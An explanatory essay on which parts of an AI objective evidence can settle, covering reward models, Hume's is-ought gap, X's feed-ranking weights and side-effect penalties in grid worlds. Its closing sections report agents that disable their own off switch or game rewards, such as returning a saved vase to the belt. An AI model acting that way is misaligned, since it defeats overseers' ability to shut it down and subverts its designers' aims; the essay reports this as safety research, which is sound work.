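# Which parts of an AI objective empirical evidence can settle

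## Objectives, predictions and value choices

The objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is whatever its designers train or set it to maximise. Engineers write some objectives by hand in a few lines of code. Other objectives are neural networks that developers fit to large collections of human judgments, as is common when training language models. Both kinds combine predictions about what an action will cause with choices about how much each result matters. Observation can show that a prediction is wrong, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether it can also show that a choice about what matters is wrong.

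Two people who disagree about what a machine should do may be predicting different outcomes, in which case a trial might settle the disagreement. If they predict the same outcome but care about different parts of it, a trial won't settle it. Telling these cases apart takes a little moral philosophy and some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A household robot can serve as the example for both.

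### Policy, reward, return and value

Suppose a robot must move four plates from a dinner table to the dishwasher. The state at each moment consists of where the plates and the robot are and how much charge the robot's battery holds. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either the action the robot will take or the probability of each action it might take. Two possible policies are "carry the plates one at a time" and "carry all four in a stack".

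A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. Suppose an engineer gives a robot +1 for each plate that reaches the dishwasher, −10 for each plate that breaks, and −0.5 for each minute it spends. The return is the sum of these rewards over the whole job. If the robot makes four one-minute trips with one plate each, the return is 4 − 2 = 2. Carrying all four plates in a stack for one minute gives 3.5 if they arrive safely and −40.5 if they all break. Many systems also multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. Engineers often choose the factor for mathematical convenience, since it keeps an endless sum finite, but it also determines how much later results count relative to sooner ones.

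The value function gives the expected return from a given state onwards under a given policy. Suppose the robot never drops a plate it carries alone, but drops a stack on one trip in twenty and breaks all four plates. The starting state then has a value of 2.0 under the one-at-a-time policy and 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 40.5, or 1.3, under the stacking policy.

Despite its name, the value function adds no value choice to those already in the reward function and the discount factor. It is a forecast, and it will be wrong if the robot turns out to drop one stack in fifty. The name causes confusion because a value in reinforcement learning is an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act according to human aims or principles) it is a moral or ethical principle. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers do not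 always distinguish the two. Below, "value function" has only the technical sense. A "value choice" is a part of an objective that settles what matters or how much, and that people can still disagree about when they make the same predictions.

Reward functions can also contain predictions. An engineer who adds a bonus of +0.2 each time the gripper closes on a plate probably does not care about gripping itself. She expects gripping to lead to a clear table, and she may be wrong, because the robot could keep collecting the bonus by picking up and putting down the same plate. So a term is not necessarily a value choice just because it is in the reward function.

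### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

An engineer can easily write a rule for counting plates but probably not a satisfactory one for judging whether a living room is tidy, though most people could look at two rooms and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method draws on economics, philosophy and optimal control, the engineering discipline of steering a system to best meet a specified objective. Developers collect judgments from annotators, who are people or sometimes models, and use them to train a reward model. This learned reward function is usually a neural network that takes in a room or a piece of text and outputs a single score.

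The annotators supply comparisons and the reward model has to supply scores, so something must connect the two. The usual link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert sets it out, the formula rests on the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, of which people's choices are a noisy reflection. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, this becomes

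P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If room A scores one point higher than room B, then d = 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368, and 1 / 1.368 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A will win about 73% of comparisons. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

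The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 104 and 103. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a room's score alone does not measure how good the room is.

Fitting the model means searching for the network settings that make the recorded choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the chosen room was ahead by one point, that probability was 73%, and the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If it was behind by one point, the probability was 27%, and the penalty is about 1.31. The program adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. The procedure is the same for language models, except that the annotator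 compares two responses to one prompt, and the network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that produces the score.

This process loses some information. Annotators often grade their preference, from "slightly better" to "much better", but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8*, slides for an RLHF course, that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A gap of one point is also ambiguous. It could equally come from one resident who wavers between the two rooms and picks A 73% of the time, or from a large household in which 73% of the residents always pick A and the rest always pick B.

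A fitted reward model thus predicts what annotators will choose, and developers can check it against comparisons they kept out of training. Accurate prediction does not show that the annotators chose well. Lambert points out that developers train reward models to classify preferences accurately, which is a different target from good behaviour in the system that later learns from the scores. Some reward models do have a factual target. For example, developers train an outcome reward model on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and in Lambert's account its output is the probability that the answer is right.

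### Weights times expected amounts

To separate predictions from value choices, it helps to write the worth of an action as a sum:

worth of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (weight of the outcome × expected amount of the outcome, given the action).

The expected amount is an average over all possible outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability. The expected amounts are the predictive components of the objective, and the weights are value choices, at least initially. For the four plates, the sum is as follows.

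| Policy | Plates delivered (weight +1) | Plates broken (weight −10) | Minutes spent (weight −0.5) | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| In a stack | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.3 |

These totals match the starting state's values computed above, as expected, because the rewards here are the events' weights, given as the events occur.

The idea of multiplying how good an outcome is by how likely it is goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. Lambert traces it from there to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and the person chooses as if to maximise its expected value. Completeness requires that she can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity requires that any outcome,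 however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options does not change her ranking of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not enough to justify the weighted sum. It assigns utility to a whole result (clear table, one plate broken, three minutes gone), and its axioms don't imply that this utility can be split into separate terms. Splitting it requires the further assumption that each part of the result contributes independently, so that a broken plate lowers utility by the same amount whatever else has happened.

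Adding up also means that enough of one thing can outweigh any other. If "films a guest without consent" has a weight of −1,000, then 1,001 delivered plates outweigh it. A larger penalty is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks that guests have a right not to be filmed, because she rejects the trade itself. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that resist this kind of aggregation, and discusses a further alternative on which people need only have enough of certain goods. In his view, reinforcement learning fits most easily with moral theories on which people should maximise something. An engineer can add a hard constraint against filming, but Gabriel notes that existing methods require her to specify it fully in advance and tend to enforce it only approximately.

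The form of the objective also fixes an attitude to risk. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a hundred plates contributes as much to the sum as the certain loss of one. A household that owns a hundred plates might reasonably mind the gamble more. The engineer could account for this by adding "no plates left" as a separate outcome with its own weight, but she can't determine from breakage records whether she should.

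These assumptions are only partly value choices, because one can also observe how far real preferences depart from them. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms' conditions are met in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can become intransitive when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. If a resident's preferences are intransitive, so that she prefers room A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce her choices. Lambert's claim is a lecturer's summary, not a measurement, and it concerns how people actually choose. Many decision theorists read the axioms as standards of consistent choice. On that reading, a resident who notices that her preferences are circular might want to revise one of them and keep the axiom. Counting her inconsistencies cannot settle whether a robot should follow her raw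 choices or a version revised to be consistent.

### Hume's gap and the fact–value distinction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), available at Hume Texts Online. He remarks that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and is not the case, then move without notice to what ought or ought not to be. The "ought", he says, expresses a new relation, and the writer owes the reader a reason for deducing it from statements of an entirely different kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)* gives his famous conclusion that statements of obligation do not simply follow from statements of fact. Scholars dispute exactly what he meant. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume’s Law*, finds two main camps, one that takes Hume to rule out logical inference from "is" to "ought" and one that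 takes him to raise a difficulty that a good argument could overcome. Qu defends a stricter reading, on which Hume excludes every form of inference between them. The robot example needs only the modest point that "the robot drops one stack in twenty" does not yield "the robot should not carry stacks" until somebody adds how much a plate matters, and that addition needs its own defence.

The fact–value distinction is broader than Hume's gap, which concerns an inference. It separates statements that report how things are from those that evaluate them, including judgments of taste such as "this room looks better". Hume illustrates it with wilful murder in the same part of the *Treatise*. He writes that when you examine the act from every side, you find motives, volitions and thoughts, but you find the vice only when you look within and notice your disapproval. That disapproval is itself a matter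 of fact, which a survey can count and a reward model can predict. Gabriel argues that even enough data about people to do this would not supply the values, because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, and somebody still has to decide whose behaviour the system learns from. The distinction has its critics, in part because words such as "harm" seem to describe and evaluate at once.

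### A test for what evidence can settle

Another passage in the *Treatise*, also at Hume Texts Online, provides the basis for a practical test. Hume says a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. His example is a person who wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and who stops wanting it once someone convinces him he is mistaken. Without such an error, Hume thinks reason can neither justify nor condemn the desire.

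Turned into a procedure for objectives, the test is this: hold the weights fixed, and ask whether more data could still change the answer. If it could, the question is empirical. With the plate weights fixed at +1, −10 and −0.5, the worth of stacking is 3.5 − 44p, where p is the probability of a drop, and the worth of carrying plates singly is 2.0. Stacking is therefore better when p is below about 3.4%. Five drops in a hundred trials would not decide the matter, since a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%. Fifty drops in a thousand would, because the interval then lies wholly above 3.4%, and the robot should carry the plates singly. (How much certainty to demand before acting depends partly on what a mistake would cost.)

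Suppose everyone accepts that the drop rate is 5%, and a second household, which has cheap plates, sets the weight on a broken one at −2. Stacking is then worth 2.9 and is the better option for that household. The two households make the same predictions but reach opposite answers, and more trials of the robot's grip will not resolve their disagreement.

The test applies to one question at a time. By this test, how much weight these residents put on a broken plate is an empirical question, because asking or watching them could change the answer, but how much weight the robot should use is not. A stated weight may also reflect an unstated prediction. If a resident insists on −10 because she believes the plates are antiques, then changes it to −2 when a dealer tells her they aren't, part of the −10 came from her belief about the plates, much like Hume's belief about the fruit.

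Some philosophers dispute the test because they think evidence can bear on the weights too. In their view, holding the weights fixed assumes from the start that it can't.

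## Writing an objective as predicted outcomes and weights

X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, ranks posts with a sum much like the one for the plates. When someone opens the "For You" feed, a neural network called Phoenix estimates the probability that they will like, reply to or report each candidate post, among other actions. Separate code multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals go near the top. The probabilities are the predictive components of the objective, and the fixed numbers are its weights. X published the weights in August 2026, so outsiders can work through the sum themselves.

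### The weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter had published an earlier version in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the formula was the most important part of that release but wasn't in the code. Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. In January 2026 X released new code that included the formula but not the values of the weights (PPC Land, 2026).

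The August release included the weighting parameters, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, which cites TechCrunch. The individual figures come from people who went through the code. Social Media Today reports the figures from Truman Dickerson, a Business Insider reporter, and they match the list in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* has the fullest list for 2023. PostEverywhere traces the two penalties to the documentation of Twitter's ranking code from April 2023. Tweet Hunter and PostEverywhere both sell tools to X users.

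| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute | −74, shared | −58.8 |
| Block | −74, shared | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, because multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order unchanged. X's penalty for a report fell from 738 times the weight of a like in 2023 to 468 times in August 2026, but over the same period it rose from about 27 times the weight of a reply to about 47 times.

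The figures also go out of date quickly. An early reading of the 2023 release, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, weighted a reply the same as 27 retweets, twice the later figure. Narayanan mentions that Twitter had already updated the file once by the time he wrote. X seems to have changed the weights again since August 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. His figures are unconfirmed. If they are right, the penalty for "not interested" has grown but now offsets 79 likes, down from 86 in August.

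### Two posts and one penalty

Suppose Phoenix scores two posts for one viewer. Post A is an argument about a local election, and post B is a photograph of a dog. The example below uses invented probabilities and the August 2026 weights, and omits the other actions.

| | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.103 |
| Post B | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.085 |

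Post A gets 0.05 from likes and 0.10 from replies, and loses about 0.047 to the small chance of a report. Its total of about 0.103 puts it above the dog post. If X doubles the report penalty, A's score falls to 0.056 and the dog post goes first. The order switches once the penalty passes 325. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so two engineers could agree on them and still disagree about the penalty, as the two households did about the plates.

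If A and B were each shown 5,000 times to viewers like this one, A would get 100 replies, 500 likes and one report, and B would get 25 replies, 600 likes and no reports. By putting A first, X gets 75 more replies, 100 fewer likes and one more report.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer also went through the code with AI help, explains that the formula multiplies predictions about one viewer by weights. It doesn't count the likes a post already has or subtract a fixed amount for each report, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which circulated after the August release, is wrong. The ratio of 468 applies to the predicted probabilities. If a post becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to draw a report from this viewer, it must become 46.8 points more likely to draw a like to keep its score.

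### What calibration can test

Engineers can check the probabilities against what viewers do. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a particular probability happen at that rate. To test Phoenix on replies, X could collect 10,000 cases where it showed a viewer a post with a predicted 2% chance of a reply, and count the cases where the viewer replied. If the predictions are right, the count should be near 200, and chance alone would usually keep it between about 173 and 227. If the count is 300, the predictions are too low, and the engineers should correct them regardless of how much they value replies.

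Predictions about reports are much harder to test because reports are rare. In the example, A loses its lead if its true chance of a report is 0.00028 rather than 0.0002. Over 10,000 showings, that would mean 2.8 expected reports instead of 2, a difference too small to detect. Over a million showings, it would mean about 280 instead of 200, which would clearly reveal the error. The formula therefore puts its heaviest weight on one of the predictions that take the most data to check.

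A predictor can pass the test and still not be useful. A model that gave every post the average reply rate would be calibrated overall but unable to rank posts. A group of posts marked 2% may be a mixture of posts at 1% and posts at 3%, so developers also need to check that the model separates the posts that get replies from those that don't. X also learns how viewers respond only to the posts it displays. If Phoenix wrongly predicts that nobody will like a certain kind of post, X may show those posts too rarely to discover the mistake. The code partly addresses this problem. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X can raise one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views.

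None of these tests can determine what the report penalty should be. Calibration compares a predicted frequency with an observed one, and neither depends on the penalty. Suppose Phoenix's predictions were perfect and A drew exactly one report in every 5,000 showings. The predictions would be just as accurate whether X's engineers set the penalty at 234, 468 or zero.

Someone who wants a larger penalty for reports may be relying on a prediction, for example that people who report a post tend to leave X. X could check that prediction in its records, but it would still have to decide how to weigh one lost viewer against 75 replies.

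### What else the weights contain

Predictions and value choices are harder to separate in the real system than in the example. According to a comment in X's code, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Foreground Digital both report, the weights reflect how much X values an action and how often the action happens. Rare actions get larger weights because their tiny probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score.

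This is odd if one reads the formula as a sum of weights times expected amounts, because the expected amount already reflects how rare an outcome is. A broken plate subtracts 10 points from the household's score whether the robot breaks one on every twentieth trip or every thousandth. If the household raised the penalty because breakages had become rare, it would cancel out the gain from having fewer of them.

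Suppose that X sets each weight by dividing the value of an action by its usual frequency, and that viewers like 2% of the posts they see and report 0.005% of them. (Both the rule and the rates are invented.) Multiplying the weights by these rates gives values of 0.01 for a like and about −0.012 for a report. X would then treat a doubling of reports as about as bad as a doubling of likes is good, and almost the whole factor of 468 between the weights would come from reports being 400 times rarer. Other rates would give a different result, so an outsider who has only the published weight can't tell how much of it is value and how much is correction for frequency.

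The correction is a factual matter and can become wrong. If people began to like half as many posts, X would need a new weight for likes even though nobody's opinion of likes had changed. The feed depends on the full weight, whatever the reasons behind it. A critic can therefore object to the 468 if she thinks it is a bad trade between reports and likes, but she shouldn't take it as a measure of what X's engineers care about.

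X also makes some choices outside the weights. After computing the weighted sum, the code multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted it. If the viewer followed B's author but not A's, A's score would drop to 0.077 and B would rank first. The code also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%.

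These multipliers could reflect an editorial preference for variety and for accounts the viewer has chosen, but they could equally be corrections to the predictions. Phoenix scores each post without reference to the others in the batch, so it cannot predict that a viewer will tire of the fourth post in a row by the same person. X could test whether the discount corrects for this by showing some viewers the repeated posts anyway. If they like the fourth post about a third as often as Phoenix predicted, the discount makes the prediction more accurate. If they like it as often as predicted, X would need another reason to keep the discount. Choosing which actions get a term in the sum is also a value choice.

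### What experiments on the feed have found

Narayanan warns against inferring a weight's effects from its size. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. He argues that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, because a score affects reach through a feedback loop in which people respond to what they see and the system then learns from their responses. To measure the effect, a company can run an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results.

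Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, made a claim about such an effect in August 2026. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, because angry replies led X to show people more of the same. He said X had therefore boosted the predictor for friends' posts, and ragebait had fallen. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him, though its writer had not noticed any improvement. Bier describes the boost as 15 times, but on the reading in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when viewer and author follow each other, which makes it four times as large. If the dog photograph came from such a friend, that would raise its score to 0.16, well above the election argument's. Whether the change reduced ragebait is an empirical question that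 an A/B test on that one weight could answer, but outsiders so far have only Bier's claim.

The most detailed independent evidence concerns the ranking as a whole. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's feed over two weeks in February 2023. Its 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw both sets in a random order and reported, for every tweet, how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set served as the comparison so that the audit would measure the effect of the ranking rather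 than people's choices about whom to follow.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, and one failed. The researchers expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

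Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Someone has to decide whether Twitter should have tried to raise time spent or how much people say they want the tweets they see.

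The researchers then tried a different objective. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Making the feed calmer therefore seemed to conflict with letting citizens hear from their opponents. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. That greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the range of political voices, so some of the apparent conflict came from how the first version handled ties.

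The audit has several limits. It compares whole rankings, so it doesn't show which weight, if any, caused the extra anger. It covers a single moment, and the formula and the model behind it have both changed since. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). The alternative feed may also have had few civil tweets from opponents to draw on, because it chose from only twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking.

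In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects from switching the algorithm off, so the result may depend on the platform or the ranking it used.

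Studies like these make it possible to predict the effects of each set of weights, such as the number of replies, the amount of anger and the shift in opinion. These predictions greatly help anyone who has to choose among the weights, and may change her mind about ones she had picked without knowing their effects. She then has to decide how much anger to accept for a given increase in replies. One way to decide is to ask users, and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed favours posts at odds with the values users state. Whether users' answers should settle the trade-off is a separate question.

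Because of the feedback loop, changing the weights can eventually change the predictions. In the example of the two posts, doubling the penalty leaves every prediction the same on the day X makes the change. Over the following months, though, people may write fewer posts of the kind that gets reported, or find new ways to attract replies, and the probabilities would drift. The engineers can keep predictions and weights in separate files, but they can't assume that changing one file won't require changes to the other.

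### Proposals to build the separation in

X's engineers keep predicted outcomes and weights apart largely because it makes the feed easy to adjust. Some AI safety researchers want the same division so that people can inspect what a powerful system predicts separately from what it may do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification, or a bound on the probability that it won't, assuming the world model is right. In this report's terms, observation can refute the world model, while the specification contains value choices.

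The main objection is to that assumption. Engineers can model a circuit or a narrow piece of machinery closely enough for a proof about the model to apply to the real system. It is much less clear that anyone could adequately model a hospital or a social network, and a proof about a bad model gives no protection in the real world. The proposal allows for world models that include estimates of their own uncertainty, which helps when the modeller knows roughly what she is uncertain about. It helps less when the model omits something nobody thought of. For example, a model of the feed might leave out the fact that people learn to tailor what they write to the formula.

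Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and suggest building a system that only predicts. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail on another AI by estimating the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is above a threshold. People would have to set the threshold and decide what counts as harm.

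Critics of this plan doubt that a system built only to predict would stay that way. Companies pay for systems that carry out tasks, and a developer who declines to build them may lose customers to one who does. A company could also easily turn the predictor into such a system by asking it which of a thousand possible actions would most increase sales, carrying out the answer, and asking again.

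## Testing predictions of side effects

The household's sum for clearing the table has terms only for plates and minutes. A robot that maximises it will knock over a vase to save two seconds, because leaving an outcome out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Dario Amodei and colleagues described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and suggested an experiment. Researchers would give an agent a simple task in a toy world, such as moving a block, put many vases in its way, and see whether it learned to avoid them without being told to.

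Engineers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers tried a single penalty for disturbing the world in general:

score = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline.

The baseline is the state of the world that the engineer compares the robot's results with. The distance measures how far the world has moved from that baseline, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the distance. She also needs a prediction of what the robot will change.

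Suppose a short route earns 10 and breaks a vase, while a detour earns 8 and breaks nothing. If a broken vase counts as a distance of 1, the short route scores 10 − λ and the detour still scores 8, so the robot takes the short route whenever λ is below 2.

The engineer can test the prediction with trials. If the robot drives the short route 50 times with a cheap vase in the way and breaks all 50, the true breakage rate is very probably above 90%. If it breaks only half of them, the expected distance is 0.5, and the short route scores higher for any λ below 4. She can also find out whether anyone can restore the vase. But, as with the weights on the plates, she can't learn from these trials whether λ should be 1 or 3.

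### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the robot on. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had taken all its actions except the latest one.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small grid worlds in which these baselines lead to different behaviour. In one, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. For illustration, the distance between two worlds is 1 if the vase ends up whole in one and broken in the other.

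| Baseline | Agent saves the vase and leaves it | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 1 at every step after it breaks |
| Inaction | 1 at every step after it would have broken | 0 once it has broken |
| Stepwise inaction | 1, once | 2, once for each move |

With the inaction baseline, the agent scores highest by collecting its 50 points and then returning the vase to the belt, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In the experiments, five of the eight versions of the penalty produced this behaviour with the inaction baseline, and none did with the stepwise baseline. The stepwise version has to account for later effects, because the vase is still whole when the agent puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore take the world after the agent's action and the world where it did nothing at that step, let both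 run on with the agent idle, and compare what happens.

In another of their worlds, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent's task is to reach another square, and it can take the dish off the belt on the way without losing time. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three distance measures led the agent to take the dish, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the agent left the dish alone.

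Taking the vase and taking the sushi are physically the same act, and the stepwise baseline can penalize both. The agent saves the vase because the researchers give it a reward of 50 for doing so, and it leaves the sushi because they give it no reward for taking it. The researchers supplied the judgement that someone should eat the sushi and nobody should break the vase.

What would happen if the agent did nothing is an empirical question. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator, so they could answer it exactly. In a real kitchen, nobody can observe the same evening both with a robot working and with it idle, but an engineer could leave the robot idle on randomly chosen evenings and compare them with the others to estimate its average effect.

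Evidence can also help decide which baseline to use. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world came to suit people's aims. The starting state makes sense for a room whose owners have already arranged it as they like, and an engineer can ask them whether they have. The inaction baseline makes more sense if processes already under way, like the sushi belt, will bring about what people want.

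Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing at any point, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so spilling the coffee adds nothing to the agent's penalty. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but then the engineer has to decide how a competent driver behaves.

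### Relative reachability

With a baseline in place, the engineer needs a distance. One option is to measure how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting there,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The distance would then be 1 − R(current state; baseline). However, any irreversible change puts this distance at its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more at no extra cost.

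Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might have wanted to reach:

distance = average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0).

The distance is the average, over all states, of how much harder the agent has made each state to reach, with any improvement counted as zero. For example, a room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible arrangements. Setting γ to 1 makes only permanent losses count. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight arrangements. Once it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so the distance is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the distance to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875.

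More damage now brings a larger penalty, but breaking the first vase adds four times as much as breaking the third, even though the vases are identical. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other ninety-nine would add just under 0.5 in total. Few owners would agree with these penalties, which result from giving every arrangement the same weight in the average. Krakovna and colleagues say that people often value access to some states much more than others, and they suggest adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback.

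They tested the measure on a level from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds by Jan Leike and colleagues. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. An agent penalized only for making the baseline harder to reach pushed the box into the corner, as did an agent with no penalty. Neither push can be undone exactly, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it, so both pushes received the maximum penalty under that measure. An agent penalized using relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

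### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Q_i(a), the return it could expect if it took action a now and then pursued auxiliary goal i as well as possible. The penalty compares acting with waiting:

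penalty(a) = sum, over the auxiliary goals, of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(wait)|

score = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale.

The scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(wait), so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel out. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 to the agent if it waits, and 10, 2 and 3 if it breaks the vase. The differences are 0, 4 and 1, so the penalty before scaling is 5, and the scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent would lose about 0.17 points for breaking the vase, compared with the 1 point it usually earned for completing its task.

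Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is based on the idea that an action that greatly changes an agent's ability to pursue many different goals probably also affects its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds and recorded whether the agent caused a particular side effect in each.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
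|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | caused | avoided | avoided |
| Bumping into a person | caused | avoided | avoided |
| Disabling its own off switch | caused | caused | avoided |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | avoided | caused | avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoided | avoided | avoided |

The comparison overstates the advantage of AUP's distance measure because relative reachability ran with the inaction baseline and AUP with the stepwise one. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests with their design choices. The AUP agent in the table also had a perfect model of its world, and a version without one failed the off-switch test.

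AUP's result on the off switch depends on penalising gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables the switch when its operators are about to shut it down becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making improvements people want. Researchers can measure how often agents under each penalty disable the switch and how much useful work they leave undone.

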